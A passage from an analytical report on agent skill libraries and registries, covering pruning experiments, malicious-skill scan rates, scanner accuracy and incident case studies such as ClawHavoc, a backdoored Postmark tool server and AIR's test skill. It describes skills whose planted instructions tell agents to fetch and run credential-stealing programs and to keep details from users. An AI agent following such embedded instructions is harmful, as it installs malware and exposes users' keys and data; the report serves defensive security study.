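| Text search | 43.4% → 35.9% | 42.7% → 35.9% |
| Graph of which skills depend on which | 44.1% → 42.0% | 42.7% → 49.0% |
| Ranking by a language model | 51.0% → 49.4% | 51.0% → 52.4% |

Text search ended at 35.9% in both versions, so the extra bad entries had no visible effect on it. The other two methods lost a little when the share of bad entries rose and gained when it did not. An agent's search method seems to matter more than library size alone.

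These figures cannot settle the question, because the paper describes the libraries inconsistently. In the main text, the degraded share rises from 15% to 90%, but in the appendix it is 0% at 200 entries and 50% at every size from 500 up. The larger libraries also contained many copies. According to the appendix, the 2,000-entry library had 229 real skills, 771 duplicates of them and 1,000 deliberately degraded variants. A public library of that size would contain many more distinct skills.

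*More Skills, Worse Agents?* supports the view that choosing the right skill is the main difficulty. A larger library could lead an agent to pick the wrong skill, or distract it even when it picks the right one. The paper separates these two effects. Agents picked the wrong skill more often as the library grew, and this explained much of the fall in success. The effect of distraction was indistinguishable from zero.

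Individual entries can slowly get worse in ways that a count of entries would not show. In *SKILL-KD*, for example, the rule for reading numbers never settled. In another case, a model without access to earlier edits and the cases behind them expanded a spreadsheet skill to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for particular cells such as P6:Q6. Those fixes recorded real failures but would be useless in another spreadsheet. Some later edits also overwrote useful skills.

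### Where pruning and revision helped

Cleaning up an existing skill library has brought modest gains. When Song, Pu and Zhao ran their maintenance system on a library of 200 skills, the success rates of seven types of agent rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. If the appendix is right, that library contained no planted defects, so there may have been little to fix. The system uses fixed rules to merge duplicates, remove little-used copies and add missing checks. This takes little compute, but it is likely to miss duplicates that give the same advice in different words.

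*Library Drift* reports much larger gains from managing a library as it grows. Zhang and colleagues selected 100 short programming tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 did not reliably solve, and used 60 for learning and 40 for testing. In each of 100 rounds, the model attempted the tasks with one skill from its library or none. When at least three failures shared a pattern, the model wrote a skill for it, following a guide to how skills should look. The system kept at most 50 active skills and retired any that had been used at least 100 times and had a poor enough record.

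Success on the test tasks rose from about 26% to 58%. When the system kept writing skills but never showed them to the model, success did not improve, so the gain came from the skills. Zhang and colleagues then changed other parts of the system one at a time. The gain fell from 32.8 percentage points to 18.7 without the writing guide, and to 7.7 when the model could no longer decline a skill the search returned.

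None of the paper's experiments tested its central claim that libraries decay when they grow without limit, because every version kept some form of retirement and a cap on size. Doubling the cap to 100 skills left the average gain almost unchanged, at 31.7 points, although results varied more between runs. The only version that made the agent worse retired skills sooner, after 20 uses instead of 100, and with a stricter threshold. Two skills survived, and success fell by 1.9 points, less than one task out of 40.

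Zhang and colleagues blame that result on judging skills from too few trials. Their scoring rule may be just as much at fault. A skill's score is

(successes − failures) / uses

and the normal system retires a skill whose score is −0.10 or lower. The rule does not ask how the model would have done without the skill. Suppose the model solves a type of task 26% of the time, and a skill raises that to 40%. The skill's score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the system retires it despite the improvement. The stricter version retired every skill that failed at least as often as it succeeded, and on tasks this hard, that would remove many good ones.

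They also give a mathematical guarantee that the success rate cannot fall far below its level without skills. Their settings allow a drop of 35 percentage points. Since the model started at about 26%, the guarantee would still hold if it failed every task.

*EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a fairer rule. A new skill must pass tests before it enters the library, and the system keeps running it on a fixed set of tasks. If its success falls well below its level at admission, the system retires it but keeps the draft for later revision. Because the system compares each skill with its own earlier record on the same tasks, hard tasks do not count against the skill. If those tasks use live services, the same test could also reveal environment drift.

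*Selm* (2026) reports an improvement with a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on spreadsheet tasks. The library began with five skills and a success rate of 17.5% on the tasks used to guide its changes. Adding five more skills made no difference. In the next round, the system added two skills and downgraded four that had received negative feedback, and success rose to 30.0%. After further edits and the removal of three skills, the final library reached 36.4%, compared with 30.0% for the model with no skills. Because the system added and downgraded skills in the same round, the gain cannot be credited to pruning alone.

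In SKILLFLOW, strong models did best at repairing their own skills, but the results for Selm suggest that a weaker model can also benefit if it gets feedback on which skills are failing. In nearly all the successful cases, that feedback came from tasks with answers a program could check.

### From one agent's library to a public one

Nearly all of these libraries belonged to a single agent, which wrote the skills, used them and saw the results. SKILLFLOW even emptied the library between task families. Any conclusion about a public library with thousands of authors is therefore an extrapolation from these experiments.

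Public libraries may do worse. The rule in *Library Drift* can retire a skill only after at least 100 graded uses. Firms that install a public skill may use it thousands of times, but they rarely have an automatic check on the result and have no obvious place to report it. Firms also use different models, so a skill that helps one agent may hinder another.

Public libraries may also avoid some of these problems. If a user installs only five skills, the agent does not have to search through thousands, so it should make fewer of the selection errors that are common with large libraries. Many skills in public libraries are written by humans, and the SkillsBench figures suggest that well-curated human skills are far more useful than untested skills written by models.

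The mix of models writing skills could change that. In SKILLFLOW, Qwen-Coder-Next wrote about five times as many skills per family as Claude Opus 4.6. If both published all their skills to the same library, about five of every six entries would come from Qwen-Coder-Next, which gained nothing from its own skills.

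## Registry scans: how many shared skills are malicious or unsafe

The skills in those experiments went wrong by accident. Public registries also contain skills written to steal passwords or take over a computer, and since late 2025 security researchers have scanned hundreds of thousands of listings to find them. Published rates of problem skills range from under 0.2% to nearly half, mostly because the researchers counted different things. A "vulnerable" skill contains something risky, perhaps through carelessness. A "suspicious" skill set off a scanner. A skill is "confirmed malicious" when someone has examined it and concluded that its author meant harm.

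### What the scans counted

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The team counted malicious code, insecure code and any pattern that could enable harm as vulnerabilities, because its scanner could not reliably tell them apart. The figure therefore includes both skills that steal keys and skills that install a package without fixing its version. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand to test the scanner, which caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 others. Allowing for such errors, the team estimates that the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

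A month later, a team with the same lead researcher searched a larger crawl of the same registries for deliberate attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, narrowed down 98,380 skills in three steps:

1. Pattern matching, helped by a language model, picked out 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran each of these in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded what it did. In 762 cases it did something suspicious, such as sending the fake passwords to an outside address.
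3. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were honest tools with security functions, such as password managers.

That is 0.16% of the skills. The December study put 5.2% in a high-severity group, with patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". At that rate, the January crawl would have contained about 5,100 malicious skills, over 30 times as many as the team confirmed. The second study certainly missed some, but most of the gap is probably because harmless software also matches the December study's patterns. For example, many ordinary programs read passwords from the computer's settings because users are supposed to keep them there.

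Publications also mix up counts of different things when they cite one another. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, and at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills. But *MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk for 1,467 malicious payloads, a number Snyk had used in the title of a blog post. That number is 36.8% of 3,984, and *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives 36.8% as the share of skills with lesser flaws, such as access keys written into the code.

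Wang, He and colleagues ran their own detector on 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries around March 2026. The detector flagged 620 skills. Two of the researchers reviewed each one, a third settled disagreements, and they judged 400 to be malicious. The largest published scan is by the security company ESET. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious.

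| Scan | Date | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Snyk | Early 2026 | 3,984 | Critical issues | 13.4% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | First half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Suspicious skills | 2.8% |
| Snyk | Early 2026 | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | At most 1.9% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | First half of 2026 | About 900,000 | Directly malicious skills | 0.3% |
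| Wang, He and colleagues | About March 2026 | 150,108 | Flagged skills that reviewers judged malicious | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 | Skills that misbehaved when run and that reviewers judged malicious | 0.16% |

The three large searches for deliberate malice found similar rates, between one skill in 300 and one in 630. That agreement could be partly luck, because rates differ widely between registries. Wang, He and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among about 38,000 entries on ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw, but 7 among about 31,000 on Skills.sh. ClawHub's rate was more than 25 times as high, so a study with a larger share of ClawHub skills would find a higher overall rate.

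Some widely reported numbers are counts, not rates. In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, and in November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) gave the count in its title. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills for the third part of the *From Automation to Infection* series, published in October, according to its follow-up post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). These submissions are useful for studying how attackers hide their instructions, but they are not a random sample of any registry.

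### Why 157 is a minimum

Liu, Chen and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern in the first step. In the skills they did run, an attack that waits more than a minute, or for a particular request, would have looked harmless. They rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that about 8 were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests about 80 among all 4,130. About 385 others contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds, which suggests about 3,850 among all 4,130. If a tenth of those 3,850 were malicious, the count of malicious skills would rise by nearly 400.

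The result has also been hard to reproduce, which is another reason to doubt it. Wang, He and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and when they ran the published detection software on them, it caught 6, though the files may have changed in the meantime. The same software caught only 9 of 100 malicious skills from ClawHub. This comparison may be unfair, because Wang, He and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and the software came from a study of other registries. But if the software's catch rate in January was anywhere near as low, 157 is a severe undercount.

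Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the registries' removal of all 157 skills as outside confirmation. This is only modest evidence, since a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

The 157 malicious skills came from a much smaller number of attackers. One actor published 54.1% of them, using a template to imitate well-known brands. Without that actor, the rate of malicious skills would be about 0.07%.

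### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious skills are this rare, even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Both figures are assumptions, though Wang, He and colleagues' detector scored close to them (92% and 5%) in a test on 200 skills. If the January crawl contained exactly 157 malicious skills, the scanner would produce:

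- 0.90 × 157 ≈ 141 true alarms
- 0.05 × (98,380 − 157) ≈ 4,911 false alarms

Only 141 of the 5,052 alarms, or 2.8%, would be real. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, the same scanner would raise 90 real alarms and 5 false ones, so 95% would be real. Developers usually report results on balanced sets like this, which are a poor guide to how useful the alarms will be in a registry.

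Because 157 is a minimum, the true share would be higher than 2.8%. With ten times as many malicious skills, the share would still be only about 23%.

An alarm raises the chance that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 630 to about 1 in 36, which justifies a closer look but not automatic deletion. However, the reviewers in Liu, Wang and colleagues' study spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that pace, checking 5,052 alarms would take 1,300 to 2,500 hours, or 9 to 18 hours for each malicious skill found.

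Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few malicious skills. A scanner that caught all 157 would add only 16 true alarms, which would barely change the share of alarms that are real. If it wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless skills instead of 5%, about half of its alarms would be real.

Wang, He and colleagues came close to that in practice. Their detector wrongly flagged 220 of about 150,000 skills, or 0.15%, and 65% of its alarms were real. It did much better than in the balanced test, probably because the harmless skills in that test were popular ones from ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of ClawHub's skills but in only 12% to 16% of those from other sources, and scripts give a scanner more to flag. The detector may also have missed many attacks, since nobody knows how many malicious skills the seven registries held.

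### How far the marketplaces' own scanners disagree

Marketplaces now show users the results of automatic checks. Holzbauer and colleagues report that in March 2026 these checks flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

Much of this difference comes from the scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same two tools on both registries. A scanner from the network company Cisco flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh, while a classifier they built on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. ClawHub still looks riskier, but by well under a factor of two.

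They then compared five scanners on 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five had checked. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these skills, nearly a third. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five. If the scanners had flagged skills independently at their usual rates, probably no skill would have been flagged by all five, so they do pick up some of the same signs. But a user who switches scanners will still get a largely different list of skills to avoid.

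Warnings this common are also easy to ignore. On Skills.sh, 45.9% of code repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with heavily installed skills, 61.4% did, partly because a repository with many skills is more likely to contain one that gets flagged.

### Checking the surrounding project

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether a skill's surrounding repository could clear it after it had been flagged. For example, a skill that logs in to servers and copies files looks alarming on its own but makes sense in a project for managing servers. They drew a random sample of skills that both the Cisco scanner and their own classifier had rated as high risk, and obtained the repositories for 2,887 of them. They then used a language model to judge whether each skill fitted its project and whether the project itself looked malicious, based on parts of the skill, the project's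 introduction and up to three other files. Only 15 skills (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub because its skills come without a repository, and ClawHub is where Wang, He and colleagues found most of their confirmed cases.

The rule that left 15 skills marked as suspicious was also narrow. It required a skill to match its project, and the project to look malicious and not be a security tool. It would therefore miss a harmful skill slipped into a respectable project. Two reviewers checked 20 repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

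The method costs about $24 for 3,000 skills, which is cheap enough for wide use. It could help a marketplace decide which alarms a person should review first. Using it to dismiss alarms automatically would be risky, because an attacker can easily write a convincing project description.

### How scanners perform on known attacks

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared nine scanning tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from real attacks. They generated another 3,214 by having a language model insert attacks into ordinary skills, then ran each one to see whether the attack worked. Skills whose attacks consisted only of written instructions also passed this check if the agent recognised the attack and refused.

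| Scanner | Caught, all malicious skills | Caught, real attacks only | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, caught about a fifth of all the malicious skills but nearly nine tenths of those that were real attacks. Most of the real attacks get the user or the agent to install malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but it caught only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys directly. Guo, Zeng and colleagues rank it second on the real attacks, but their figures for individual types of attack imply that Sentry's scanner did better.

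VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate is also weak evidence of its accuracy, because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it scanned across ClawHub as a whole.

Attacks written as plain instructions were harder to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks but only 74.8% of the instruction attacks, and Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 46.9% and 18.7%. Tools built for related problems did badly in other ways. One detector of hostile prompts flagged every skill, whether malicious or harmless.

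### A few campaigns behind most known cases

Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills (81%), and 607 of the 703 used the same trick of asking for fake required software. For this reason, Guo, Zeng and colleagues argue against judging scanners on real attacks alone, because a tool can score well by recognising one campaign. Their collection method exaggerates the pattern, though, because they started from public reports and then looked for more skills by the same accounts. This favours prolific attackers over those who published one skill under one name.

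Other collections show similar repetition. Wang, He and colleagues recovered 597 malicious uploads from ClawHub's history, many from mass campaigns such as ClawHavoc. After they removed identical copies, 100 remained. Blocking known accounts and exact copies would therefore have stopped a large share of the known attacks with almost no false alarms, though attackers could then vary their files and open more accounts.

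It is less clear how often real attacks target the agent itself. Guo, Zeng and colleagues found only 12 skills (1.7%) that tried to change an agent's goals, identity or rules. By contrast, Snyk's technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes heavy use of hostile instructions that malware scanners often miss. Of the flaws Liu, Chen and colleagues found in their 157 skills, 84.2% were in the instruction file and only 8.5% were in separate program code.

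Much of this conflict is about how to classify cases. A sentence that tells an agent to install fake software is a hostile instruction, but it delivers ordinary malware. Guo, Zeng and colleagues mostly count such cases as malware delivery, even though they use one to illustrate hostile instructions. A scanner that reads only the program files will miss the sentence however it is classified.

### What scanning can protect against

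Scanning works best against known attacks. Wang, He and colleagues found 262 of their 400 malicious skills on three marketplaces that already had security checks. The checks therefore let some attacks through, but a crawl can't show how many they stopped because it doesn't include blocked skills.

A scan also covers only what the skill contains at the time. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* describes skills that look harmless at first but do damage two, three or more stages later. The scanner would have to follow each stage, and the attacker can change the last stage after the scan.

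The skill itself can also change after a scan. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to code on GitHub instead of keeping their own copies. If a repository's owner changes their account name, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and publish different code at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that were vulnerable to this takeover, including one with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names and advised the marketplaces to distribute copies directly, as ClawHub does. A stored copy doesn't change after the scan, so the result still applies to what users install.

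Marketplaces could use scanners to hold back the riskiest uploads for human review and rescan them whenever their content changes. They still need protections that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as signatures and limits on what a skill may do.

### Low quality is more common and less measured

Most users are more likely to encounter a bad skill than a malicious one. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed on marketplaces no longer existed at the address given, about a fifth of the entries on the two marketplaces that link to outside code. Earlier, in December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped 7,353 of the 42,447 skills they had collected (17.3%) because the repositories were gone.

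Carelessness inside a working skill is harder to notice than a missing skill, which fails visibly. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied a sample of 1,218 skills in detail and found that the most common problem was a required package with no fixed version, which appeared in 156. Such a skill is exposed to environment drift, and it could install a harmful update if an attacker takes over the package. The sample deliberately included extra examples of rare problems, so 156 in 1,218 is not an estimate for all skills.

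These are also only the kinds of poor quality that a security scan can detect. A skill that applies last year's tax rate, or leaves a step out of a safety inspection, contains no suspicious code and would pass every scanner described here. To measure how common such skills are, researchers would need to take a random sample of public skills and have agents attempt tasks with known answers, with and without each skill. Afsar's test of 400 randomly chosen tool servers is a partial model, but it checked only whether each server started. A skill can load correctly and still give wrong advice, so a subject expert would have to write the tasks and check the answers.

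## Incident reports: attacks through skills and tool servers

Scans can count malicious skills, but case reports give more information about why people installed them and who eventually noticed. Enough dates and first-hand statements are available to reconstruct three criminal campaigns: a fake tool server for the email service Postmark in September 2025, the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub in early 2026, and a family of copied skills on Skills.sh in July 2026. In June 2026, the security firm AIR also ran a test on real users with a harmless skill.

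### The fake Postmark server

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as receipts and password resets from their software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, keeps an official tool server on GitHub that lets agents send email through a Postmark account. Postmark says it had not published that server on npm, the JavaScript package registry. An outside developer copied the official code and uploaded it to npm as "postmark-mcp".

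The first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer. An agent using the tool saw no sign of this, because each email still reached its recipient.

The security company Koi found the backdoor when its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, and iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* gives the same two-day gap. This timeline doesn't fit Koi's description of the attack as a betrayal of long-standing trust, in which a tool can be legitimate "for months" before becoming malicious. The package cannot have built much of a reputation with fifteen versions in two days, so users probably trusted it mostly because of Postmark's name and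 because the code worked.

A rule against installing packages less than a month old would have stopped this attack, but it would do little against an attacker who really did wait for months.

Koi reported the package to npm and wrote to the developer, who deleted it without replying. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding email. Postmark had no control over the package and could only warn people to remove it, check their email logs and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

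Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, in three steps:

1. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use.
2. It treated each of the resulting 300 as a separate organisation.
3. It assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

Koi calls this a guess. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's lifetime. npm's download counts include automated downloads by mirrors and security scanners, which fetch each new version, so a burst of sixteen releases would have raised the number. Neither Koi nor Postmark identifies a victim.

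### ClawHavoc

The ClawHavoc attackers relied on publishing a large number of malicious skills. In early February 2026, Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 to be malicious, of which 335 belonged to this campaign. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 29 skills with names similar to ClawHub's and 28 supposed software updaters.

The skills came with professional-looking documentation that listed a malware program as a prerequisite to install. On Macs, the malware was a tool for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

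These skills were harmful from the day they appeared, so a competent review at publication could have caught them. A quick review might have missed two of the six malicious skills outside the main campaign. Those two offered a working search tool for a prediction market, with a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code. The backdoor opened when someone ran a search, so checking only the installation steps would not have revealed it.

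OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. Its total is higher than Koi's, but both reports list the same attacker-controlled server, so they almost certainly describe the same campaign. ClawHavoc is therefore better confirmed than most cases.

OpenClaw, which runs ClawHub, first responded by letting users report bad skills, according to the security vendor Secure Blink. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates OpenClaw's announcement of automatic scanning to 7 February. OpenClaw said VirusTotal would check every new skill and re-scan all active ones daily. ClawHub would block skills judged malicious and put a warning on suspicious ones.

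OpenClaw said that scanning with VirusTotal was "not a silver bullet", because a hostile instruction in plain language matches no known virus. But the scanner suited ClawHavoc, which delivered ordinary malware. VirusTotal caught that kind of malware almost every time in *MalSkillBench*.

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's total is cumulative and does not separate skills uploaded before 7 February from those uploaded later, so the increase does not show that the new scanning failed.

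Removing the malicious skills proved harder than finding them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February, while a variant with an almost identical name stayed up and had nearly 100 installations. The security company Trend Micro found that skills taken down from ClawHub were still in its GitHub repository and on other sites, including SkillsMP and Skills.sh. OpenClaw could clean up only its own marketplace. None of these accounts includes a count of victims, and the closest substitute is the number of installations of individual skills.

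### The copied skills on Skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a more patient attack. The attacker imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use, and published the Paperclip skills while they were still harmless:

- **2 July 2026:** The attacker registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's, then copied the project's entire source code.
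- **5 July:** Skills.sh recorded the first installations. The skills were unchanged copies of the real ones.
- **11 July:** The attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the repository. It told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The skills were already on the Skills.sh list of trending items that day.
- **1 August:** Zenity Labs found the skills while running a large batch in a test environment to prepare a conference talk.
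- **2 August:** Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report.

The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in the setup guide, which agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. The skills also told agents that the attacker's copy was the only supported version and warned them not to use the real package.

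The same attacker tried PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, with much less success. Outside researchers and an automated Amazon service spotted one malicious package in under two hours on 13 July, and a researcher caught a second within an hour on 20 July. The skills lasted 22 days after the attacker altered them. PyPI has many more people watching it, which probably explains part of the difference. The Python packages also contained the theft program itself, whereas the skills contained only instructions to fetch it, which are harder for a scanner to recognise. Despite the quick detection, both PyPI projects recorded downloads until 26 July.

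Skills.sh had security checks. Snyk had announced that it would automatically audit skills submitted there, and AIR had tested its own skill against the site's scanners in June. It is unclear how those scanners rated the Paperclip copies.

#### What 1.7 million installs means

The most widely repeated number from this case is 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs warns that this is the combined total of several skills' counters, not the number of unique users.

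The total seems to count most installations six times, once for each skill. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six skills, an average of about 7,770 each, and the leading skill had 7,800, so the six counters were almost equal. Later in the campaign, several skills showed nearly 300,000 each, and six times that is close to the total. The most likely explanation is that most users installed all six skills at once. If so, there were about 300,000 installations, including repeats and any automated ones.

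The number of victims must be smaller still, because an agent that already had Paperclip running had little reason to open the setup guide. Zenity Labs saw the theft program work in its own tests, so the attack was real, but the company does not know how many people were affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* nonetheless put victims in its headline, next to "1.7 million downloads".

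### AIR's test with a harmless skill

AIR wanted to show that a skill could pass every check and become dangerous afterwards. Its skill offered to use Stitch, a Google design tool, to build a web page for a business. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted it to a skill collection on GitHub with around 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under a project that many people trusted. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

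The skill directed agents to a documentation page for setup instructions. The page was on a site that AIR controlled, with an address that looked like Google's. At first the address led to the genuine documentation, and scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Skills.sh passed the skill. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but an attacker could have used the same method to take anything the agent could access.

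In September, the programmer Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's story against the records on GitHub. Combined with the news reports, this makes it possible to sort the firm's claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A popular collection accepted the skill | Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub |
| The skill contained no malicious code | Hoppe read the file, which was still online in September |
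| The documentation address was not Google's | Hoppe compared it with the real one |
| Scanners can miss what is behind an outside link | The Hacker News says others have demonstrated this independently |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR only |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR only |
| Preparation took less than an hour | AIR only |

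Readers also cannot tell from the public file when AIR changed the documentation page, because the page was on AIR's own site. Whenever the change happened, the test's main lesson is that the maintainers had approved a file that sent agents to a page its owner could rewrite at any time.

Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. This supports AIR's conclusion only partially at most, because Trail of Bits drew a slightly different one, that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until a fixed scanner accepts it.

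AIR's figures warrant caution. The firm announced $50 million in funding to build what it calls a firewall for agents. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of its investors, praises AIR's practice of finding a hole, publishing it and then releasing a product to close it. It also presents the 26,000 figure as an established fact. The news article *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) is more careful and attributes the figure to the company.

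### The gap between review and use

An artifact can change between its review and the moment an agent loads it, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The review remains valid only if everything the agent reads or runs is unchanged.

The cases show three ways the content an agent relies on can change. In the Postmark case, the developer released a new version under a familiar name. With the Paperclip copies, the attacker edited the files behind an existing listing. In AIR's test, the skill stayed the same, but the page it linked to changed. A hash check would detect the first two changes but not the third, because the linked page was not part of the skill.

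Ordinary software documentation has long contained outside links, but an agent may simply run a strange installation command that might make a person stop and question it. AIR's skill made this more likely by telling the agent to treat the documentation as the final authority and not to bother the user with technical details.

Hoppe points out that, apart from the wrong address, all of this would have been sensible advice for a new and fast-changing product. A marketplace that banned such instructions would therefore reject many legitimate skills, but if it allowed them, somebody would have to check who owns each address. Re-scanning each skill daily, as ClawHub does, limits an attacker's time to the interval between scans, but only if the scans also cover the linked pages.

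### What the cases have in common

All of these artifacts relied on someone else's reputation, and none of the attackers needed to break into the organisation they imitated. The fake email server used Postmark's name, some ClawHavoc skills imitated ClawHub, the July attacker imitated Paperclip, and AIR used both Google's product and a popular GitHub project.

Provenance checks would offer limited protection against these attacks. The July attacker controlled the look-alike domain and GitHub organisation, so would have passed an ownership check like the official MCP Registry's, and users would still have had to know which name was the right one.

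Outsiders also made the discovery each time, and the table shows how long it took.

| Case | Harmful content first available | Public warning or removal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark server | 17 September 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 9 days |
| ClawHavoc | 27 January 2026 | 2–3 February 2026 | About a week |
| Copied skills on Skills.sh | 11 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 22 days |

The Postmark end date comes from Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), and the ClawHavoc end date comes from Secure Blink's timeline of the first widespread reports. Koi says its software detected the Postmark backdoor as soon as it appeared, so at least part of those nine days may have passed between that detection and the public warning.

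In the Skills.sh case, the companies able to remove the skills acted within half a day of hearing about them, but had left them on a trending list for three weeks before that. Earlier detection would have made much more difference than faster takedowns, and so would a delay before newly changed skills reached users.

### What case reports leave out

Koi, Zenity Labs and AIR all sell security products or services, and Koi's two reports end by promoting its own. Their findings may still be correct. Outsiders can check file contents, version numbers and dates, and several did so for Postmark and ClawHavoc. Estimates of scale are much harder to check and are also the most useful figures for selling protection.

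Errors tend to grow as other outlets repeat a story. Koi wrote in general terms about tools that are legitimate for months before they turn malicious. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* turned this into a claim that the backdoor had forwarded emails "for months", when the malicious version was less than two weeks old. A long list of organisations reporting a case can also mislead. Spectra Assure Community's *postmark-mcp* lists malware reports from Koi, Snyk, the Open Source Security Foundation and ReversingLabs, but these may not be four separate discoveries, since Snyk's advisory credits a Koi researcher.

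A few detailed cases are also weak evidence of what is typical. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, though more scanning may explain part of the increase. Hardly any of those skills have a published history, and the ones that do were unusually numerous, popular or easy to explain.

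All three criminal campaigns sent stolen data to an outside server or installed known types of malware, and security companies look for those signs. A skill that steers purchases towards one supplier might do neither, and the same is true of a legitimate skill that has gone out of date. Security companies also have little reason to investigate an outdated skill, because there is no attacker to expose.

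## Experiments on shared memory: poisoned and misapplied entries

Memory entries are less stable than published skills, which keep their wording until someone edits them. After each session, the memory system condenses and merges entries and adds new ones, so an error in one entry can reappear later in others, in different words. Some researchers have studied this by planting hostile text in a memory store, and others by using only reasonable requests from well-meaning users.

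### The path of an entry

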